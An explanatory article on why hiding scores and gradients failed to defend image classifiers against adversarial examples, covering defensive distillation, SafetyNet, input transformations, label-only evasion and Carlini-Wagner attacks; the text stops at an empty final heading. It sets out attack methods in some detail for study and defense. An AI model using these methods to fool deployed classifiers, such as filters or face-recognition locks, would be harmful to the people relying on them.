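# Why hiding scores and gradients failed as a defense against adversarial examples

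## What can an attacker see of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, are set by training on pictures that people have already sorted. Someone can make a network misclassify a picture by deliberately altering it slightly, often by too little for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. GoogLeNet, an image network from that year, classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to each pixel no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

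In the following years many researchers proposed ways to harden classifiers. Several proposals did well in their first tests mostly because they hid something attackers were using: the model's gradients, its scores, or everything except the predicted class. Images that fooled the model still existed, and attackers found them by changing their method. How they did so depends on what a classifier computes and which parts of that computation an outsider can see.

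### From pixels to a label

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The list is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and pictures that look alike are usually close together in that space.

The network turns the list into one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes is given a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.2 for fox and 0.9 for dog. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives probabilities that add up to one, here 0.846 for cat, 0.140 for fox and 0.014 for dog. Logits and probabilities both count as scores. The label is the class with the highest score, here "cat", with no number attached.

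The decision boundary between cat and fox is the surface where the two logits are equal, and an adversarial example is an image that someone has pushed across such a boundary. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, which is harder. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack that only makes the classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

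The push has to be small, and "small" needs a measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms in common use:

- L0 counts how many pixels changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

Adding 0.007 to every value of the 224-by-224 picture is a change with an L-infinity size of 0.007 and an L2 size of about 2.7. Turning one pixel of a greyscale picture from black to white is a change of size 1 on all three norms. None of the norms matches human perception well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" as a representation of real threats. They kept it because it is exact, and because a model that fails against this attacker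 will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may add any perturbation up to a fixed size. Nobody can compute it exactly for ordinary networks, since that would mean checking every permitted perturbation. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a vulnerable model look robust.

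### What the gradient is good for

During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the network is on a picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so the loss rises as that probability falls. The cat photograph above has a loss of 0.167. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

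The gradient shows an attacker how to change an image to raise the classifier's loss. It is a list with one entry for each of the image's 150,528 pixel values, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes slightly. An entry of 0.4 means that increasing the value by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0004. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network, but it requires the network's architecture and weights.

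Goodfellow and colleagues turned the gradient into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct class, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the permitted L-infinity size of the change. The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign. To make the classifier output a chosen class, the attacker instead computes the loss for that class and moves the pixel values the opposite way to lower it.

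Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such a small step has a large effect because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.01. Moving all 150,528 values by 0.007, each in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, while the gap between cat and fox in the invented example is only 1.8. If the attacker picks each direction by coin toss, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.027. Real networks are not weighted sums, so the arithmetic is only a guide, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in much the same way. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered test pictures and a deeper network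 89.4 percent. That step is a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily because they are nearly pure ink on blank paper.

The gradient gives the attacker the correct direction, up or down, in which to change each of the 150,528 pixel values. Without it, the attacker has to guess at random, unless the directions can be recovered some other way. Stronger attacks depend on the gradient even more, because they take many small steps, recomputing it after each one and trimming the total change to the permitted size. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps.

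### Levels of access

Suppose an attacker tries a tiny perturbation on the cat photograph that moves the logits from 5.00, 3.20 and 0.90 to 4.98, 3.23 and 0.90, which is progress toward fox. Whether the attacker can detect this depends on what the classifier returns.

| What the attacker can read | Original picture (cat, fox, dog) | After the tiny change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and so the gradient | The useful direction for every pixel value | No trial needed |
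| Full scores | 0.8461, 0.1399, 0.0140 | 0.8399, 0.1459, 0.0142 |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Label | cat | cat |

An attacker who has the model's weights can mount a white-box attack, using the fast gradient sign method or a stronger one. An attacker who sees only the full scores cannot calculate the gradient, but can estimate it by changing the picture slightly and seeing how the scores change. This is called a score-based attack. Each picture submitted to the model is a query, and estimating the gradient once for the 224-by-224 picture takes more than 150,000 queries if the attacker changes one pixel value at a time. Other methods take fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions.

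Rounding hides the tiny change, but a second change of the same kind would lift fox to 0.152, and the rounded figure would jump from 0.1 to 0.2. The label is much coarser. It would stay "cat" through 36 such changes, until the two logits tied, and only then flip. A label-only attack (also called decision-based or hard-label) uses nothing but the label, so it has to get its directions from where the label flips.

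Products differ in what they return. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, described several that were available at the time. Clarifai's service for detecting indecent pictures returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only the top few classes, and those scores did not add up to one. Google Photos showed users labels with no numbers. Researchers disagree about which case is typical. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, held that real applications rarely expose scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, considered scores for a few top classes the most likely arrangement, and found that only one of the 164 attacks they surveyed was built for it. They probably have different products in mind, since a service sold to programmers has a reason to report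 confidence, whereas a car or a face-recognition lock just acts on its decision. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) treats label-only access as the most realistic case, in line with Brendel and colleagues, and reports that attacks using it can need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

An attacker may be limited in the number of queries as well as in what each answer contains. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack that needed a million would cost about $2,400. By contrast, Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a locked, encrypted area of the processor. The attacker can query it without limit but cannot read the weights.

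A transfer attack needs little or no information from the target. The attacker computes gradients on a different model, often a trained copy called a substitute, and then tries the resulting pictures on the target. This works often enough to matter because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

### A secret model and a published defense

People speak of "hiding the gradient" in two situations that call for different evidence.

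A company that deploys a secret model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers submit pictures. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked such models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but they used only the labels, to test the weakest attacker they could define. Such an attacker lacks the weights, and the company wants to know how much harder that makes an attack.

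An image classifier's defense should not count on much more than the weights staying secret. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography, security engineers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and rely only on a small secret such as a key. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) applies the rule to classifiers, where even an attacker without the weights may know which defense is in use. Carlini and colleagues add that the owner must be able to replace the secret easily, and that nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. Weights meet neither condition well, since replacing them means training again and every answer the model returns depends on them.

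A research group that publishes a defense describes its method, often releases the code and weights, and claims that the model resists a white-box attacker, who has full access to it, for perturbations up to a stated size. Anyone can then compute the model's gradients by backpropagation, but these may be zero, random, or point in the wrong direction. Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking and gave the example of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture. Its output changes only in jumps, so the gradient between jumps is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the term obfuscated gradients only for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, not for models that develop misleading gradients during training. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, is the best-known early case of masking.

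The two situations can look alike to an attacker, because the usual attack fails in both. But the published defense comes with the claim that no small perturbation changes the model's label, and a useless gradient shows only that one way of searching for such a perturbation fails. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a model changed to report only the most likely class instead of probabilities. This removes the gradient, but the model still misclassifies every image it got wrong before.

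Some researchers have instead assumed an attacker who sees only part of the system. HGD, a defense that cleans up a picture before classifying it, was tested against an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know that the cleaning step exists. Carlini and Wagner defined this attacker in a 2017 paper. Athalye and Carlini objected that the definition served only to study an extremely weak attacker and to show that some defenses fail even against one.

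White-box testing has since become the most common kind in the field because it allows the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). An attacker who knows everything about a published defense can also use weaker attacks, ignoring the gradient and reading only the labels from a private copy of the model. No company charges for those queries or counts them, so the charges and limits on queries that give a secret deployed model some protection barely apply.

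## Why did hiding scores and gradients look like a defense?

Between 2015 and 2017, most attacks on image classifiers began by computing a gradient. Researchers tested new defenses by running those attacks against them, and when the attacks failed, they concluded that the model was robust. Some believed they had made the network smoother and did not intend to hide anything. Others deliberately added non-differentiable parts and considered this a strength.

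### Small gradients as a sign of a smooth model

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that large gradients make attacks easy, because a small change to the picture then produces a large change in the output. Their defense, defensive distillation, retrained the network in a way that shrank its gradients. They wrote that a smaller gradient "means the DNN model learned during training is smoother" (DNN stands for deep neural network).

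This reasoning is partly sound. Suppose the cat logit exceeds the fox logit by 1.8, and the gradient of that gap has an L2 length of at most 0.5 at every point around the picture. The gap then shrinks by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, so cat and fox cannot tie within an L2 distance of 3.6. But this guarantee holds only if the gradient stays that small all the way to the boundary. A probability could stay at 0.99 until the picture has moved by 0.5, then drop almost at once to 0.01. Its gradient at the picture would be zero even though there is an adversarial example just past 0.5.

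Papernot and colleagues measured gradients at the test pictures themselves. They knew this didn't show how the network behaved farther from those pictures, since elsewhere in the paper they objected that limiting a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains it only very close to the training pictures.

They also measured robustness more directly, as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which they estimated from the perturbations their attack found. On MNIST, this average rose from 1.55 to 13.79 percent of the pixels after distillation. But the attack chose its pixels using the same gradients that distillation had shrunk, so a larger perturbation could mean that the decision boundary had moved away, or only that the attack was now choosing pixels badly. The attack also stopped after 112 pixels, or 14.3 percent of an MNIST picture, so the new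 average is close to what an attack would produce by running to its limit on nearly every picture.

They justified trusting the attack by saying that existing attacks "are designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". They added that even if an attacker knew about the defense, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". They conceded that other attacks might do better and listed three for future work.

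They did not recommend secrecy, and they assumed an attacker with access to the trained network, or to a copy good enough to attack. They only implied that a missing gradient protects a model, by concluding that a model was robust because an attack had failed. OpenAI later wrote, similarly, that neither defensive distillation nor adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, "was explicitly designed to perform gradient masking", but that both ended up doing it.

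### Defenses built to have no gradient

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, accepted that concealing the gradient did not protect ordinary networks, because an attacker can use the gradient of a similar network. They thought their own design was an exception and called concealment "highly effective for SafetyNet".

SafetyNet adds a detector to an ordinary classifier. The detector makes a code for each picture by rounding each value in one of the network's last layers to one of two or four levels. It compares this code with stored examples and rejects the picture if the code looks adversarial. An attacker therefore has to fool the classifier and get past the detector with the same picture. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the comparison has almost no gradient unless the code is already close to a stored one. Lu and colleagues described the result as "a hard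 discrete optimization problem" for the attacker and reported that "this form of gradient obfuscation is quite robust", though a year later Athalye and colleagues used nearly the same phrase to describe a flaw in defenses.

Lu and colleagues tried to get around their own defense, SafetyNet. They replaced the rounding with a smooth curve and widened the comparison, so that a gradient existed, and then attacked the classifier and detector together. Most of these attempts failed. The most successful attack against SafetyNet was DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest decision boundary. It got 22 percent of its pictures past SafetyNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 45 percent on ImageNet. Against an earlier detector whose gradients were easy to follow, it got 96 and 100 percent through. An extra rule that rejects pictures the classifier is unsure about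 cut DeepFool's ImageNet figure against SafetyNet to 2 percent, though an attack that changes only a few pixels still got 23 percent through.

Those numbers show that DeepFool does much better with a good gradient than with a poor one, but not whether fewer adversarial examples existed. On that question, Lu and colleagues offered a theoretical argument. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The pictures that produce a particular code can form several disconnected pieces, so the set need not be convex, "implying that the optimization problem is intractable". But a non-convex problem is not necessarily intractable. Finding adversarial examples for an ordinary network is also non-convex, as Papernot and colleagues had pointed out, and gradient attacks almost always solve it well enough.

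Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, altered each picture before classifying it. Their two best methods rebuild the picture. Image quilting assembles it from the nearest matches among a million small patches of clean training photographs. Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest picture that fits them.

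Guo and colleagues argued that quilting should remove the perturbation because a quilted picture contains only pixels the attacker never touched. This reason is fair and doesn't depend on gradients, although the attacker's pixels still decide which patches the method picks. But Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of the two methods to "their non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". They expected median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbors, to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They also saw a disadvantage in adversarial training because "an adversarially trained network is differentiable, which implies that it can be attacked". By that standard, any network with a usable gradient is weak, regardless of where its decision boundaries lie.

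The argument for randomness was better. If the defense rebuilds the picture differently each time, the attacker needs one perturbation that works on most of the versions. Finding one is harder and takes more computation than fooling the classifier on a single fixed picture, but that does not show that no such perturbation exists.

The tests could not settle whether the transformations worked as a defense, because the attacker had the network's weights but did not know that the transformations existed. Guo and colleagues had criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. Their comparison with an adversarially trained network shows how much the attacker's ignorance mattered. Under the DeepFool attack, the adversarially trained network classified 1.84 percent of pictures correctly, while a combination of their transformations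 reached 51.51 percent. DeepFool had the full gradient of the adversarially trained network but only part of the gradient of the transformation defense. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this favored their method, and left attacks designed to circumvent the transformations to future work.

### Label-only attacks on simpler classifiers

An attacker without a usable gradient can still submit images and read the labels, but for photographs this did not look like much of a threat. When Brendel and colleagues introduced a label-only attack in 2017, they wrote that no effective attack of this kind had yet scaled to data like ImageNet. The obvious method is to move the image in a random direction until the label changes, but they noted that this gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

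In the weighted sum from the cat example, random changes mostly cancel, so closing the gap of 1.8 with them typically takes a change of about 0.46 per pixel value, nearly half the brightness range. If every value moves in the right direction, a change of about 0.0012 is enough.

Computer security researchers already knew that labels could be enough to attack simpler classifiers. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied a spammer who can send messages to a filter and see only whether it blocks them. The spammer has one blocked message and one that gets through, and wants the smallest change that gets the sales pitch past the filter. The filter is linear, meaning it adds up weighted features of a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

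With features that vary continuously, the attack works as follows:

1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time. The label flips at some point, and the feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly on the decision boundary, then move it one unit away.
3. Change each other feature on its own until the label flips. A feature that flips the label after a change of 0.25 has four times the weight of one that needs a change of 1.
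4. Go back to the original pitch and change only the feature with the most weight for its cost.

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that evades the classifier, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended this to any two-class classifier with one convex region in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). They showed that an attacker does not need to reconstruct the convex boundary, which can take exponentially many queries.

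If the blocked region is convex, an attacker can search for the smallest change that evades the classifier, where the size of a change is its L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The changes of size at most *C* form a diamond around the original message, and each corner changes one feature by *C* in one direction. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks the whole diamond, so any evasion must be larger than *C*. If one corner gets through, the attacker has an evasion of size *C*. Either result narrows the range, and the attacker tries another *C*. With 150,528 features, there are 301,056 corners. Ten rounds narrow a thousandfold range to within 1 percent, so the basic search takes about three million queries. Nelson and colleagues found versions that need fewer.

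Brendel and colleagues set both results aside as specific to linear or convex-inducing classifiers. Their objection is correct for deep networks, because the region of pictures that a network labels "cat" can bend and have several separate pieces. The network may therefore label every corner "cat" and still label a picture between them "fox". Lu and colleagues relied on this kind of irregularity when they argued that SafetyNet was hard to attack. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can submit any point, but pixels have a limited range, and a corner with *C* above 1 would move one pixel value by more than the full distance from black to white.

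There was reason to think that labels would not help an attacker against a deep network, but that reason applied only to the known methods. The older work had also shown that finding one point across a boundary can take far fewer queries than learning the boundary, and that idea does not require convexity.

### A model that names only its most likely class

In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* tested the idea of hiding scores with a thought experiment, which OpenAI also published. In it, a classifier stops reporting probabilities and names only its most likely class. This looks like a defense because the attacker no longer knows which way to change the picture. But every picture still gets the same label, so Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that the model is no more robust and that "we have just given the attacker fewer clues".

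The definition of an adversarial example makes this exact. Write $z_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on picture $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The adversarial examples within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ are

$$A(x) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \arg\max_i z_i(x') \neq y \,\}$$

The set $A(x)$ depends on the logits only through the label, so withholding the logits and probabilities leaves it unchanged for every picture. Robust accuracy therefore stays the same, which shows without any experiment that hiding scores does not make a model robust.

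The argument does not show that an attacker can find a member of $A(x)$ with few queries. Lowd and Meek described a classifier for which labels are nearly useless. Its inputs consist of yes-or-no features, and it accepts only two inputs. The attacker has one and wants the other. With 100 features, the attacker has to guess among about 10^30 possible inputs. If the classifier also reported how many features matched the wanted input, the attacker could find it in about 100 queries by flipping each feature once. Hiding the score does protect this classifier, for the same reason that a password check should not report how many characters are right.

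Image classifiers are not much like password checks. Misclassified pictures fill whole regions, and neighboring pictures usually share a label, so each label also gives some information about the pictures around it. This makes an efficient search for misclassified pictures plausible but does not prove that one exists, and Goodfellow and Papernot did not try to prove it. They relied instead on the observation that a model returning only its most likely class will "very often" misclassify adversarial examples built on a substitute model.

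Switching the output mode, as in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment, changes no labels, but the defenses people had proposed did more than that. Distillation trains a new network, and quilting gives the network a different image. Either could in principle have removed some adversarial examples, so the thought experiment alone doesn't show that they failed. There was separate evidence about distillation. Adversarial examples built on another model often fooled distilled and adversarially trained networks even when direct attacks on those networks failed. Goodfellow and Papernot inferred that both methods do more to flatten the model than to correct its mistakes. Papernot was also the first author of the distillation paper.

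Brendel and colleagues pointed out that training a substitute model from the target's labels alone worked on simple datasets such as MNIST, but that nobody had yet shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Other transfer attacks did work on those datasets, but they needed information about the target's training data.

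## What did defensive distillation change inside the network?

The main effect of defensive distillation was to multiply the logits by a large number, which made the gradient too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so it never changes a label. Distillation trains a new network, so it could have moved the decision boundaries farther from ordinary pictures, but that was not its main effect.

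### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small one to copy the probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and hoped to gain resistance to attack instead. Their method relies on a softmax with an extra constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

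Here $z_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ and $F_i(x)$ its probability. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. At $T = 20$ the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.846, 0.140 and 0.014 become 0.366, 0.335 and 0.299. The order of the classes stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the training pictures and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
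2. Run the teacher on the same pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train another network of the same design, the distilled network, to reproduce the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new pictures.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting its training pictures too tightly, and the temperature to shrink its gradients. For the temperature they worked out how the probability of class $i$ changes with pixel value $x_j$:

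$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, F_i \left( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

If the logits stay fixed, a higher $T$ makes this smaller. But the fourth step sets $T$ back to 1, and the factor $1/T$ disappears. Papernot and colleagues argued that the lower sensitivity "is encoded in the weights during training" and so survives the change. They left a formal analysis to future work.

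### The claims of 2016

They tested the defense with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 test pictures from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each picture to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. The success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose.

| Training temperature | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, attack success |
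|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defense had little effect on accuracy on unaltered pictures. At a temperature of 20, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51 to 99.05 percent, and the CIFAR-10 network's rose from 80.95 to 81.39 percent.

The row for a temperature of 1 shows the effect of soft labels without the extra division. The network distilled at that temperature was almost as easy to attack as the ordinary network on MNIST and slightly easier on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless attributed much of the defense's success to the soft labels. They had also trained an MNIST network on crude soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for every other class, and the attack still succeeded 86 percent of the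 time. They concluded that defensive distillation worked better because the teacher's labels carried finer information about which classes resemble each other.

In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a single network at a high temperature without a teacher, then set the temperature to 1 and attacked it. Its accuracy and resistance matched those of full defensive distillation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that the defense's effect comes from the high training temperature.

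Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that JSMA uses on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The average size of the gradient was below 10^-40 for 8 pictures in the ordinary network and for 7,908 in the network distilled at a temperature of 100. They reported that distillation reduced gradients by a factor of up to 10^30.

They ran these computations in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice on graphics processors. A 32-bit number loses precision below about 10^-38 and becomes zero below about 10^-45. So for nearly four-fifths of the pictures, the gradient was at or beyond the limit of what a 32-bit number can represent.

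### Logits a hundred times larger

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the gradient disappeared. Training pushes the probability of the correct class toward 1. When the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can reach the same probability by making its logits 100 times larger, and that is roughly what happens. On MNIST pictures, they found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100, about 83 times as large. Katzir and Elovici saw growth of about 15 times at a temperature of 30, on a version of MNIST with only two digits.

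This growth invalidates the argument from the formula, which assumed fixed logits. If the logits grow in proportion to $T$, their slopes grow too and cancel the factor $1/T$, so the network is no smoother during training. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits keep their larger size, and the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class.

In a classifier with only two classes, cat and fox, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that class minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. For a cat photograph, both derivatives have magnitude $1 - F_{cat}$, and backpropagation scales the entire gradient at the pixels by this factor. If the cat logit exceeds the fox logit by $g$, the factor equals $1/(1 + e^{g})$.

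| | Ordinary network | Logits 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between cat and fox logits | 6 | 600 |
| Probability of cat | 0.9975 | 1, to 260 decimal places |
| Gradient factor | 0.0025 | 2.7 × 10^-261 |
| Gradient factor in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Label | cat | cat |

Suppose that changing the photograph by a distance of 1 in some direction steadily closes the gap until the label flips to fox. Halfway there, the ordinary network's gap is 3 and its probability for cat has dropped to 0.953. The other network's gap is still 300, and its probability is 1 to 130 decimal places. At 99 percent of the way, the ordinary network's probability for cat is 0.515, while the other's is still 0.9975. Both labels flip at the same distance, but the second network's probability stays flat almost all the way and then drops suddenly.

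Papernot and colleagues had published a hint of this. They reported the network's average confidence in its CIFAR-10 predictions, counting each wrong prediction as zero. At a temperature of 20, this average was 81.06 percent and the network's accuracy was 81.39 percent, so its confidence averaged about 99.6 percent on the pictures it classified correctly. They considered the rise in confidence a benefit.

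An attack can work even when the gradient is tiny. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each entry, so shrinking the gradient by a factor of 10^30 does not change the step. The step fails when the entries round to zero, because zero has no sign.

### Dividing the logits by T

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the distilled network's logits by $T$ again before applying the softmax. In the two-class example, this reduces the gap from 600 to 6 and returns the gradient factor to 0.0025. The rescaled network gives every picture the same label as the deployed network, so any adversarial example the attacker finds with it also works on the deployed network.

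Carlini and Wagner also asked why JSMA had failed, since the attack as first published uses the logits and not the softmax. Papernot and colleagues told them privately that they had used a different version, which attacked the distilled networks through the probabilities, whose gradients had vanished. That was part of the answer, but the version that uses logits also fails, for another reason.

That version chooses two pixels at a time. For each pair, it calculates how much the change would raise the target class's logit and how much it would raise the total of the other logits. It accepts a pair only if the target's logit goes up and the total of the others goes down. Suppose that changing a pair would raise the target's logit by 10, raise the least likely class's logit from -100 to -85, and leave the rest unchanged. The change would help the attack, because a class at -85 has no chance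 of winning, but the attack skips the pair because the total of the other logits rises by 15. Carlini and Wagner found it surprising that the method worked even on ordinary networks, and argued that distillation makes the flaw worse by making the logits larger.

Carlini and Wagner's account of this failure is probably incomplete. Multiplying every logit by exactly 100 would multiply both totals by 100 for every pair of pixels, so the attack would choose the same pixels as before. Distillation must also have changed the logits unevenly, perhaps by making the logits of unlikely classes vary more. Carlini and Wagner reported only the overall size of the logits, which is not enough to confirm this.

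Their modified attack made three changes to JSMA:

- It took gradients of the probabilities, after dividing the logits by $T$.
- It ranked pixels by the target's gain minus the gain of the other classes, where JSMA had multiplied the two. Probabilities always add up to one, so this amounts to choosing the pixel that raises the target's probability most.
- It examined single pixels in place of pairs, which made each step 768 times cheaper.

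On MNIST networks distilled at a temperature of 100, JSMA had succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong class 96.4 percent of the time and changed 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures Carlini and Wagner tried between 1 and 100. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86 percent of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, compared with 36.4 for the distilled network. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had designed the modifications for distilled networks. The attack's success on distilled networks still rules out the idea that distillation had made adversarial examples rare.

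### Attacks that ignore the scale of the logits

A month later, in the longer paper that also set out the three norms, Carlini and Wagner introduced attacks that work on ordinary and distilled networks without any special adjustment. For a picture $x$ and a target class $t$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

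The first term keeps the perturbation small. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. With $\kappa$ at 0, $f$ reaches zero when the two are equal, and pushing further does not lower it. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the image never reaches the boundary, and if it is too large, the search settles for an unnecessarily large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that worked.

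Because $f$ is a difference of logits, its slope does not shrink when the network becomes very confident. If all the logits grow by a factor of 100, the same perturbation solves the problem with a $c$ that is 100 times smaller, and the binary search finds that $c$.

The choice of $f$ also mattered for ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on MNIST. Against the hardest target classes, attacks using some of the probability-based functions succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases, while attacks using either of the two logit-based functions always succeeded. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss also always succeeded, but needed larger perturbations. The average gradient of this loss was about 2^-20 at the original picture and 2^-1 at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. Distillation made this problem much more severe.

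The new attacks succeeded every time on networks distilled at a temperature of 100, for all three norms and both datasets. The next table gives the average perturbation size when the attacker picks a wrong class at random as the target.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
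| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value, which is a fair reading for MNIST. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found that the average L2 distance to an adversarial example had a correlation of only -0.05 with temperature, while the success of JSMA fell as Papernot and colleagues had reported. If a higher temperature had moved the decision boundaries, the distance should have grown.

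The CIFAR-10 results are slightly more favorable to defensive distillation, since the L2 and L-infinity distances nearly doubled. The paper does not report a test of whether that increase depends on the temperature, and it could come from retraining alone. Either way, an L2 change of 0.60 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image averages less than three steps per value on a scale of 255, which is far too little to support the original claims.

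### Simple attacks that already worked

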